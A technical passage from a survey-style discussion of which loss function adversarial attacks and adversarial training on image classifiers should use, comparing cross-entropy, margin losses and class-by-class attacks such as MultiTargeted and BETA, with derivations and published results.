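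The kinks are the smaller problem. Mądry and colleagues reply that kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. A version of the theorem also covers functions with kinks, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies it to adversarial training. That version still requires at least one truly optimal perturbation. If the attack finds only a suboptimal one, the computed gradient may be zero, and training then stops making progress.

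For approximate maximisers, Mądry and colleagues suggest shrinking the allowed set to a region in which PGD's endpoint has the highest loss. The theorem then holds for that region, so a weight update lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD has found. But the trainer wanted to lower the loss over the whole original set, and it may rise elsewhere. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the attack is inexact, and relies on the good results of adversarial training in practice.

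In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found an error in a corollary that Mądry and colleagues had derived from Danskin's theorem. The error remains even if the network is smooth and the attack is perfect. According to the corollary, the negative of the loss gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The proof takes $h$ to be the gradient at that maximiser and shows that the worst-case loss rises along $h$ at a rate of at least $\|h\|^2$. If the worst-case loss were differentiable, it would therefore fall along $-h$. But when there are several maximisers, it can have a kink and rise along both $h$ and $-h$.

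*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture course by one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a short counterexample. The maximum of $x\delta$ over δ between −1 and 1 is $|x|$. At $x = 0$ every δ is a maximiser, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to $x$. A step against this gradient makes $x$ negative and increases $|x|$.

No step could have helped in that example, because $x = 0$ is already the minimum. With two weights, the same failure can occur even when improvement is possible. Suppose perturbations A and B both give a loss of 1, and the loss under each is linear in the weights, with gradient (2, 1) under A and (−1, 1) under B. The attack returns A first.

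| | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Step of 0.1 against A's gradient | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Further step of 0.1 against B's gradient | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A smaller learning rate doesn't prevent the rise in the second row, because a step of size $t$ against A's gradient raises the loss under B to $1+t$. But lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses. Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes many maximisers to find such a direction.

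Exact ties may be unusual in a real network, but near ties cause much the same problem. If the loss under B starts at 0.99, A is the only maximiser and the theorem applies, but a step against A's gradient lowers the worst case only if the step is smaller than 0.01. Near ties appear to be common. Cevher's slides for a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues show that PGD runs from different starting points end at perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses.

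Even so, the error has done little visible harm to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from the minibatch. PGD training still did better in the far more common networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this, and Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The last row of the table suggests one possible reason. After the first step B is the worst case, so the attack returns B, and the second step more than makes up for the damage. Real training takes thousands of steps and starts each attack from a new random point, so it has many chances to correct a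 bad step.

A better descent direction also doesn't guarantee a more robust model. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied DDi to classifiers of film reviews. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.8% to 56.5%, but much of this gain was due to gradient masking. DDi normalises the gradients used in the weight update, which made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. Adding the same normalisation to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%. The apparent gains largely disappeared when Raina and colleagues recalibrated the models' confidence.

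Mądry and colleagues defend the method empirically, by showing that the cross-entropy on PGD examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A falling loss is weak evidence by itself, because a network can also learn to have a low loss on examples from a poor attack, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. The attack and the training use the same loss in that case too, so matching the losses helps only if the attack gets close to the maximum.

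### The guarantee from low cross-entropy

At test time, the argument for using the training loss doesn't depend on Danskin's theorem. A trainer who has lowered the worst-case cross-entropy is claiming that no allowed perturbation makes the cross-entropy large, and the most direct way to check this is to search for one that does. If a stronger attack on cross-entropy finds much higher values than the training attack did, training has not met its objective, regardless of accuracy.

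A low enough worst-case cross-entropy also rules out errors. Suppose that, for a given image, cross-entropy stays below log 2 (0.693) everywhere in the box. Then at every allowed image $x'$

$$-\log p_y(x') < \log 2, \quad\text{so}\quad p_y(x') > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the true maximum of cross-entropy over the allowed images is below 0.693, the true class has more than half the probability on every one of them. No wrong class can match it, so the model classifies them all correctly, and changing the attack loss cannot help the attacker. Any adversarial example must have a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, whether the attacker found it by maximising the margin loss, by random search or in some other way.

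The threshold is 0.693 for any number of classes, but the range in which cross-entropy doesn't determine whether a prediction is correct grows with that number. With ten classes, a prediction can still be correct at a cross-entropy just under log 10, or 2.30, if the other nine classes share the remaining probability evenly.

Training lowers an average over images, and the guarantee carries over to averages in a weaker form. Let ρ be the average worst-case cross-entropy. Every image that an attacker can get misclassified contributes at least 0.693 to the average, and no image contributes less than zero. The share of such images is therefore at most

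$$\frac{\rho}{\log 2}.$$

If the average worst-case loss ρ is 0.1, at most 14.4% of images have an adversarial example, so robust accuracy is at least 85.6%. Once ρ reaches 0.693, the bound on that share is 100% and is no longer useful. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' model misclassified 54.2% of test images under PGD-20, so its ρ on the test set must be at least about 0.38.

Mądry and colleagues stress that solving the min-max problem helps only if the loss at the solution is small. They found that whether it is small depends heavily on the size of the network. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer to every image. Making their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider raised its accuracy against PGD-20 from 43.7% to 45.8%.

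The guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it. If the highest cross-entropy PGD finds for an image is 0.5, the box may still contain a misclassified image with a cross-entropy of 0.8. When the maximum is above 0.693, the model may correctly classify the point where cross-entropy is highest, which is the main objection of those who prefer to attack the margin.

### Measured accuracy under the two losses

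Mądry and colleagues tested their models with PGD on both cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss. In its original form, the Carlini-Wagner loss is the margin loss, capped so that it stops rising once the wrong class leads by a chosen amount. Mądry and colleagues also ran a high-confidence version on MNIST, with that amount set to 50.

| Dataset | Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
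| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 40 | 1 | 93.9% |
| MNIST | Targeted | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 7 | 1 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 20 | 1 | 45.8% |
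| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 30 | 1 | 46.8% |

Cross-entropy was the slightly stronger attack loss on both datasets. With 40 steps and one start on MNIST, the gap in accuracy was 0.8 points, or 80 of the 10,000 test digits. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.0 point, or 100 images. Extra computation made a bigger difference on MNIST, where going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

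In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the cross-entropy attack took 20 steps and the Carlini-Wagner attack took 30. The extra steps should have favoured Carlini-Wagner, which still did slightly worse, so they don't explain cross-entropy's lead. But the size of the lead at equal step counts is unknown. The tables also give a single figure for each attack, with no measure of how much it varies between random starts. They don't show how many images the model misclassified under each attack but not the other, so its accuracy against the two combined may be below 45.8%.

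The losses differed more in transfer attacks, where the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. Against the CIFAR-10 model, examples made on an independently trained copy left 64.2% accuracy with cross-entropy and seven steps, and 78.7% with Carlini-Wagner and 30 steps. The cap on the Carlini-Wagner loss probably accounts for part of this. The loss stops increasing once an example fools the copy by the required amount, so the example may fail on a network with a slightly different decision boundary. The MNIST results fit this explanation. Examples from an independently trained copy left 97.0% accuracy with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss, 96.4% with the high-confidence version and 96.0% with cross-entropy. When the source network had a different architecture, the high-confidence version was stronger than cross-entropy, leaving 95.7% accuracy against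 96.4%. Transfer results are therefore weak evidence about which loss is better when the attacker has the model's own gradients.

Mądry and colleagues also invited the public to attack their networks, which withstood the attacks at least for a while. In the 2018 version of their paper, they report about fifteen submissions for MNIST, the best of which reduced accuracy to roughly 93% without access to the model's weights. No CIFAR-10 submission improved on their own transfer attack.

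### Many random starts and the first-order adversary

This view depends on PGD coming close to the highest cross-entropy in the box, both for Danskin's theorem and for the guarantee. As evidence that it does, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. These losses were also much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

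These runs did not all find the same point. The distance between two endpoints was close to the distance expected between two random points in the box, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 45 times ε, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two endpoints but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the box contains many separate peaks, and an attacker can expect much the same loss from any of them.

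From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack will find local maxima with significantly higher loss than those PGD finds. An attack is "first-order" if the only information it uses about the model is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand all first-order attacks. They compare this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing time can break it, even though an attacker with unlimited time could. Most optimisation in machine learning relies on first-order methods, so they consider the restriction minor.

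The conjecture goes well beyond the experiment, which used only five images per dataset and ran the same algorithm on the same loss every time. If that algorithm tends to miss some kind of maximum, repeating it will not reveal the problem. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima may exist, and claim only that first-order methods would have difficulty finding them.

Similar losses also don't imply similar outcomes, because local maxima with nearly equal loss can lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. On MNIST, increasing the number of starts from one to twenty at 40 steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. For about 280 digits, then, PGD failed from the single start but found an adversarial example from another. The experiment measured cross-entropy, so it is much stronger evidence that PGD nearly maximises cross-entropy than that it finds nearly every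 error.

This evidence is also in some tension with the use of Danskin's theorem. Many distant peaks of almost equal height make PGD look reliable for measuring the worst-case loss, but they also mean that a training step that uses the gradient at one peak may fail to lower the others.

### Why PGD still works on a model trained to resist it

PGD on cross-entropy remained slightly more effective than PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, even against a model trained throughout to resist the cross-entropy attack. Training on an attack's own examples might be expected to make that attack a poor test of the model, as happened with FGSM. There are at least three possible explanations for the PGD result, and only one depends on the attack using the same loss as training.

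**Training keeps the gradients informative.** The trainer lowers cross-entropy at the points PGD finds by following cross-entropy gradients. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so if it takes enough steps, distorting the loss surface near the starting point won't easily stop it. The network has to lower the loss over a wider region, and the gradients of that loss remain a useful guide to where it is high. Training doesn't directly do the same for other attack losses. On this explanation, the best loss for testing a model is the one used to train it.

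**PGD already finds nearly maximal loss.** If the attack comes close to the highest cross-entropy available, training can lower the measured loss only by lowering the actual maximum, not by hiding the worst points from the attack. The random-start experiment supports this explanation. The explanation does not depend on the attack loss matching the training loss, because an effective search would also work on a model trained with another loss.

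**The two losses often give the same steps.** With two classes they always do, as in the two-pixel example, and the proof is short. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, a method that trains networks to keep images far from the decision boundary, use a smoothed version of the margin:

$$s = \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j} - z_y.$$

Cross-entropy is a function of $s$ alone, since

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j-z_y}\Big) = \log(1+e^{s}).$$

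Differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \frac{e^{s}}{1+e^{s}}\,\nabla_x s = (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x s.$$

The factor $1-p_y$ is positive, so the gradients of cross-entropy and the smoothed margin $s$ have the same signs. If there are only two classes, the sum in $s$ has one term, so $s$ is the wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, which is the margin loss. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so from the same starting point and with the same step size, it produces the same image at every step under either loss, unless the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Cross-entropy is also an increasing function of the margin in the two-class case, so the two losses have the same maximisers, and the argument from Danskin's theorem covers an attack that maximises either.

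With more than two classes, the gradient of the margin loss includes only the leading wrong class, while that of cross-entropy weights all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. For the logits (2, 1, 0) used earlier, with the first class true, the second class gets 73% of the weight and the third 27%. If brightening a pixel raises the second logit by 1, lowers the third by 4 and leaves the first unchanged, the margin loss rises, so PGD brightens the pixel. For cross-entropy, the combined effect is 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 4, or −0.35, so PGD darkens it. If the third logit were −3 instead of 0, the second class would get 98% of the weight, and PGD would brighten the pixel under both losses. A ten-class classifier behaves almost like a two-class one whenever a single wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability. The gap between the losses would then be small no matter how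 the model was trained.

Ding and colleagues show that the smoothed margin exceeds the true margin by at most $\log(K-1)$ for $K$ classes, which is 2.20 for ten. They initially wanted to train on the margin, but its gradient was unstable because it jumps when a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one, so they used cross-entropy for the weight updates. This is a practical reason to use cross-entropy as the training loss, but not as the attack loss.

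Mądry and colleagues' results weaken some of these explanations but don't show which is right. The claim that PGD already finds nearly maximal loss is hard to extend to finding errors on MNIST, where more steps and starts uncovered errors in another 390 digits. The claim fits CIFAR-10 better, since Mądry and colleagues report that varying the attack's other settings beyond 20 steps made no significant difference there. Their tables don't show how the probability was divided among the wrong classes, so we can't tell from them how often the ten-class models behaved like two-class ones.

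More importantly, every model in those tables was trained with cross-entropy. Under all three explanations, the gap between the attack losses should be small for such a model. Telling the explanations apart requires training models with different losses and attacking each one with both cross-entropy and the margin, using the same number of steps and starts. If training keeps the gradients of its own loss informative, changing the training loss should change which attack loss is stronger. If PGD searches well, or if one wrong class usually dominates, changing the training loss should make little difference to which is stronger.

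## The view that the attack should measure misclassification directly

On this view, the attack should maximise a function whose sign shows whether the model is wrong, such as the margin loss. Someone who tests a model wants to know whether it misclassifies any allowed image, but PGD on cross-entropy searches for the allowed image with the highest loss. *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (2024) gives the usual reason for treating these as the same search, which is that training lowered the cross-entropy, so raising it should hurt accuracy. The paper adds that cross-entropy does not always give the best attack.

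### Seven attack losses compared

The experiment most often cited for this view predates PGD training. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tried to break defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. Existing attacks succeeded against it 0.5% of the time, while their new attacks succeeded on every image.

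These attacks do not work like PGD. They aim for a chosen wrong class $t$, and instead of staying inside a fixed budget they look for the smallest change that reaches it, by minimising

$$\|\delta\| + c\, f(x+\delta).$$

The function $f$ should be zero or less exactly when the model outputs class $t$, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily $f$ is weighted relative to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner tried seven choices of $f$ on 1,000 MNIST cases. The results below are for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values clipped to the valid range after each step. Distortion is the Euclidean length of the change, averaged over successful attacks.

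| Function | Success | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | 100% | 4.11 |
| f2: highest other probability minus the target's | 74% | 15.06 |
| f3: smoothed version of f2 | 74% | 15.84 |
| f4: shortfall of the target's probability from one half | 71% | 7.60 |
| f5: logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.47 |
| f6: highest other logit minus the target's | 100% | 3.41 |
| f7: smoothed version of f6 | 100% | 3.43 |

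In Carlini and Wagner's table, cross-entropy always succeeded, though it needed changes about a fifth larger than the logit margin did. Three other functions failed in more than a quarter of cases, so the table doesn't support their claim that cross-entropy performed worst of the seven.

They attribute its weakness to the lack of a single constant $c$ that suits the whole search. The gradient of f1 averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the attack should also keep the change small. PGD has no such constant, its budget is fixed, and its sign step discards the size of the gradient, so this argument against cross-entropy doesn't apply to PGD unless the gradient rounds to zero.

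The loss f5 did almost as well as the logit margin, which weakens the case further. Its printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which must be a mistake. The natural correction, $-\log(2p_t)$, is the cross-entropy of the target class minus a constant.

Both f2 and f6 compare the target class with its strongest rival, and both reach zero exactly when the target's score matches the rival's. But f6 works better because it compares logits, while f2 compares probabilities, which barely change while the model is confident and so give the attack almost no gradient to follow. An attack loss therefore needs a usable gradient as well as the right sign. This ranking may depend on the setting, since *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) argues that a margin between probabilities beats the logit margin when the budget is fixed.

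Vanishing gradients also weaken PGD on networks that have no defence. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, studied ordinary networks whose large weights had pushed the cross-entropy on many images almost to zero. When PGD failed on an image, they attacked it again, this time lowering the cross-entropy of the second most likely class. At a budget of 4/255, this cut the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 6.26% to 0.10%. For a network trained on TinyImageNet, accuracy fell from 7.94% to 4.10%. Ordinary PGD had the same total number of runs, so extra attempts do not explain the difference. The new attack still uses cross-entropy and changes only the class, which suggests that the vanishing gradient was the problem.

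In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), a single-step attack on one network needed Carlini and Wagner's f6 loss to produce adversarial examples, and f6 also gave stronger examples on the other networks. But the choice of loss was only part of the difficulty, because PGD also struggled with that network and needed 200 steps and a random start a tenth of the usual size.

### Why maximising an upper bound can miss errors

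Robey and colleagues object to cross-entropy as the attack's loss because it is only an upper bound on the classification error, so raising it need not cause a misclassification. This objection would hold even if the attack computed every gradient exactly and always found the maximum loss.

Suppose a classifier has four classes, the first class is the true one, and the attacker can reach either of two images.

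| | Probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | correct | 1.27 | −0.15 |
| Image B | (0.45, 0.55, 0, 0) | wrong | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The zeros stand for negligible probabilities. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses image A, which the model classifies correctly, while one who maximises the margin loss chooses image B, the adversarial example.

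*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* points out an identity that explains the difference. For any wrong class $t$,

$$-\log p_y + \log p_t = z_t - z_y,$$

because the logarithm of the summed exponentials cancels. Raising this difference means taking probability away from the true class and also giving it to one rival. Raising cross-entropy requires only the first of these, and image A has spread the probability so evenly that no rival wins.

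The conflict can arise at any cross-entropy between $\log 2$ and $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Pick a value $L$ in that range. The true class then has probability $p = e^{-L}$, which is between $1/K$ and $1/2$. If the other classes share the rest equally, each has

$$\frac{1-p}{K-1} < p,$$

and the prediction is correct. If one class takes all the rest, it has $1-p$, which is more than $p$, and the prediction is wrong. For four classes the range ends at 1.39, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it ends at 6.91.

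These examples assume that an attacker can face such a choice. Robey and colleagues show that this can happen even with a linear classifier. Their classifier has two inputs and three logits, $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$, and the first class is the true one. The clean image is (0, −1) and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 0.8. The highest cross-entropy within the budget is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct. The attacker can also reach (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.92.

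This particular failure depends on the Euclidean budget, under which moving one input leaves less allowance for the other. In a box with ε = 0.8, both inputs could move all the way to (0.8, −0.2). That image has a cross-entropy of 1.16 and is an adversarial example, so the two losses would agree. A box doesn't remove the problem in general, though. Consider an image with one pixel and a classifier with four logits that vary linearly with it:

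| Pixel value | Logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest allowed | (0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 1.04 | correct |
| Clean image | (0, −0.15, −5.25, −5.25) | 0.63 | correct |
| Lightest allowed | (0, 0.2, −10, −10) | 0.80 | wrong |

A perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would always choose the darkest pixel and miss the misclassification. PGD does better because it only increases the loss step by step from its starting point. From about two thirds of the possible starting points, cross-entropy rises toward the lightest pixel, so small steps lead PGD to the adversarial example.

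Restarts raise the chance of success further, but only if the attacker keeps any image that fools the model, rather than just the one with the highest loss. The general PGD procedure in Gowal and colleagues does this by checking the 0-1 error after every step. PGD then uses cross-entropy to choose each step and the 0-1 error to choose which image to keep, so the choice of cross-entropy does less damage in practice than the argument about perfect maximisers implies.

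An average attack loss can mislead for similar reasons, although a recent example is weaker than it looks. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks against PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1, the networks had similar mean cross-entropies (0.388 and 0.440) and similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%). The apparent mismatch comes from comparing those losses with the accuracies at a budget of 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%. The losses also came from one start on 3,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack, while the accuracies came from three starts on the whole test set. The experiment shows that robustness at one budget need not extend to a larger one, but it provides little evidence that networks with similar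 losses can have different accuracies at the same budget.

### How much of the training guarantee survives

The average worst-case cross-entropy, divided by log 2, is an upper bound on the robust error, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that using a surrogate loss in adversarial training "voids all guarantees" on robustness.

Their argument does show that a tighter bound is available. Let $x_M$ be the allowed image with the highest margin loss. Setting aside exact ties, the robust error on that image's original satisfies

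$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{CE}(x_M)}{\log 2} \;\le\; \max_{x'} \frac{\mathrm{CE}(x')}{\log 2}.$$

If any adversarial example exists, $x_M$ is one, and its cross-entropy is at least log 2. Lowering cross-entropy at $x_M$ therefore lowers a closer bound on misclassification than lowering the worst-case cross-entropy does. Robey and colleagues use this reasoning to describe adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the margin loss and the trainer minimises cross-entropy, so one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

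*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) further qualifies this view by proving bounds for two classes that connect success in minimising the surrogate to success in minimising the robust error, given conditions on the loss or the data. One bound covers convex losses that are consistent for the data distribution, meaning roughly that minimising the surrogate also minimises the robust error. The bounds do not answer the objection to the attack, because that objection arises only with three or more classes.

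### One attack for each wrong class

The margin loss also has a weakness. Maximising it favours whichever wrong class scores highest at the current image, and that class may not outscore the true class anywhere in the box. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel and three classes. The attack succeeds only if it starts on one side of the clean image, because on the other side it moves toward a class that never outscores the true one. With one random start it succeeds half the time, and with two it succeeds 75% of the time. In a more extreme version, it succeeds only 25% of the time with two starts.

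The remedy is to attack every wrong class separately and keep the best result. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack and Robey and colleagues' BETA ("best targeted attack") share this core:

```
for each wrong class j:
    x_j = random point in the box around x
    for each attack step:
        g   = gradient of z_j(x_j) - z_y(x_j) in x_j
        x_j = project(x_j + step(g))
return the x_j with the highest z_j(x_j) - z_y(x_j)
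```

Each run has a target class, but the attack as a whole is untargeted. MultiTargeted changes the target at each restart and keeps any misclassified image it finds. BETA updates the perturbations for all the classes in parallel. In the main tests, both attacks replaced the sign step with an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. MultiTargeted used Adam, and BETA used RMSprop.

The computation required grows with the number of classes. Attacking a ten-class model takes nine runs per image, and attacking an ImageNet model would take 999. MultiTargeted can reduce the number of runs by targeting only the most likely wrong classes.

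Robey and colleagues' Proposition 1 states why this search has the right objective. Let

$$M^\star = \max_{j \ne y}\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\big(z_j(x') - z_y(x')\big).$$

$M^\star$ is the highest margin loss within the budget, so if it is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example, and otherwise the budget contains no adversarial example.

A perfect search that maximised the logit differences would find every error. But the proposition requires the true maximum, which the attack may not reach on a deep network. As with cross-entropy, a failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no error exists.

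When the model is linear, each logit difference is linear in the pixels, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum over the box from any starting point. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted, with one run per wrong class, always finds an optimal attack when the network is linear throughout a convex budget. Robey and colleagues present their proposition as more general because it covers any network, but it describes the exact solution, while Gowal and colleagues' theorem describes what an algorithm reaches.

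Gowal and colleagues also ran a million random trials with linear classifiers that had one input, three classes, and weights and biases drawn between −1 and 1. Where an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two starts found it 96.16% of the time and MultiTargeted found it every time. All of ordinary PGD's failures occurred when only one wrong class could get the highest score, and it succeeded in 92.39% of those cases. This matters for testing defences, because few wrong classes can get the highest score in a good classifier.

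No such ranking holds for nonlinear networks. Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which the set of reachable outputs is not convex and PGD on the ordinary margin loss is more likely to succeed than separate attacks on each class.

### Scores on released models

Gowal and colleagues tested MultiTargeted on networks with public leaderboards: the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group, and a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images. For comparison, Gowal and colleagues tuned ordinary PGD on each network by trying different losses, optimisers and step sizes. The combined attack in the table rotates through the nine logit differences and the margin loss.

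| Network | Leaderboard's PGD entry | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry's group | 89.62% | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's group | 45.21% | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 56.53% | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% |

The networks from Mądry's group are the ones it initially kept secret for its public challenges. They may not be the networks in the group's published tables, so the fair comparison is within each row.

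Most of the fall in accuracy from 45.21% to 44.03% on CIFAR-10 came from extra computation rather than the new objective. The leaderboard's PGD entry took 200 steps per image, 20 from each of ten starts, while the combined attack took 200,000. With 180,000 steps each, tuned PGD left 44.51% accuracy and MultiTargeted left 44.05%, a difference of 46 images in 10,000.

On the TRADES network, the leaderboard's entry of 56.53% came from 1,000 sign steps on cross-entropy. Tuned PGD reached 54.05% with 50 steps from each of 20 starts, which is also 1,000 steps if the leaderboard's attack started only once. Tuning therefore accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.5 points between 56.53% and 53.07%. The tuned attack could use the margin loss, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the optimiser, step size and restarts. At 180,000 steps, attacking each class separately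 found 63 more errors than tuned PGD.

On MNIST, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack by 22 images. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to how linearly the networks behave around each image. Their CIFAR-10 models are almost linear there, which should suit MultiTargeted, but Mądry's MNIST network is not, so extra restarts help more than extra targets. Results on two other MNIST networks are consistent with this explanation. On a small network that behaves more linearly, MultiTargeted left 73.56% accuracy and ordinary PGD left 74.13%. On a larger one, ordinary PGD was stronger, leaving 91.98% compared with 92.96% for MultiTargeted. Giving MultiTargeted nine times as many restarts on the larger network lowered the accuracy to 92.05%.

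The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. Xie and colleagues released two ImageNet networks, one standard and one with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal signals. The denoising network looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

MultiTargeted's gains come from giving every wrong class its own search, so they are not mainly evidence for the margin loss over cross-entropy. On the CIFAR-10 networks, a single start per class was more effective than ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts. Gowal and colleagues report that the two losses do about equally well on most models, with the margin slightly better in some cases. Mądry and colleagues found a similarly small difference, with cross-entropy ahead by about a point or less.

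### How BETA compares with PGD and AutoAttack

Robey and colleagues compared BETA with ordinary PGD on small CIFAR-10 networks. They tested each network at two checkpoints, the one with the best robust accuracy on held-out images and the last one. MART, another variant of adversarial training, gives more weight to images that the model misclassifies.

| Training | Checkpoint | PGD-10 | PGD-40 | BETA, 10 steps per class |
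|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Best | 46.74% | 45.91% | 43.64% |
| PGD | Last | 39.90% | 39.45% | 40.21% |
| TRADES | Best | 47.85% | 47.76% | 44.31% |
| TRADES | Last | 42.31% | 42.92% | 40.97% |
| MART | Best | 49.08% | 48.41% | 44.81% |
| MART | Last | 41.12% | 41.55% | 41.22% |

On the best checkpoints, BETA left accuracy 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than PGD-40 did. It also computed 90 gradients per image instead of 40 and used a different optimiser, so the difference can't be attributed to the objective alone. On the last checkpoints its advantage shrank, and on the PGD-trained network ordinary PGD was stronger. In two rows PGD-40 did worse than PGD-10, which suggests that gaps of about half a point mean little.

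The comparison with AutoAttack used nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on a public leaderboard. BETA took 30 steps per class from a single start, while AutoAttack ran its four attacks with up to 100 steps and five restarts. The strongest model's accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. The largest gap was on a model with 66.75% accuracy under BETA and 66.58% under AutoAttack. Across the nine models, accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher under BETA, or 3 to 17 images in 10,000, and BETA was 5.11 times faster on average.

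BETA gives nearly the same estimate as AutoAttack with much less computation, although AutoAttack was stronger on every model. One of AutoAttack's components, APGD-T, also attacks wrong classes one at a time, but with a different loss. When Robey and colleagues ran APGD-T alone for 30 steps, it equalled BETA on one of the nine models and beat it on the other eight, by at most 0.13 points. BETA's results are good evidence for searching class by class, but they don't show that the plain logit difference is the best loss for each search.

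## The view that no single loss is reliable

Cross-entropy is the stronger attack loss on some models and the margin loss on others. Some researchers conclude that it is a mistake to search for one best loss. They argue that every loss fails badly on some model and that an evaluator can't tell in advance which model that will be, so it is safer to run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein made the main case for this view, with a new loss, a new version of PGD and a re-test of more than 50 published models.

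### How large logits disable cross-entropy

Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves a model's answers unchanged but can make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero, as in the earlier example with logits (2000, 1000, 0). With two classes and logits (2, 0), a factor of 100 raises the lead from 2 to 200 and cuts the probability of the wrong class from 0.119 to about 10^−87. Networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit number format that cannot hold positive values below about 10^−45, so the probability rounds to zero, the whole gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

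The trouble starts well before a lead of 200. The gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

With two classes in single precision, $p_y$ typically rounds to exactly 1 once the true-class logit exceeds the other by about 17, and the true-class term of the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The wrong-class term stays nonzero until the gap reaches about 103. Between those values, PGD still steps in the direction that raises the wrong-class logit, but the step no longer takes the true-class logit into account.

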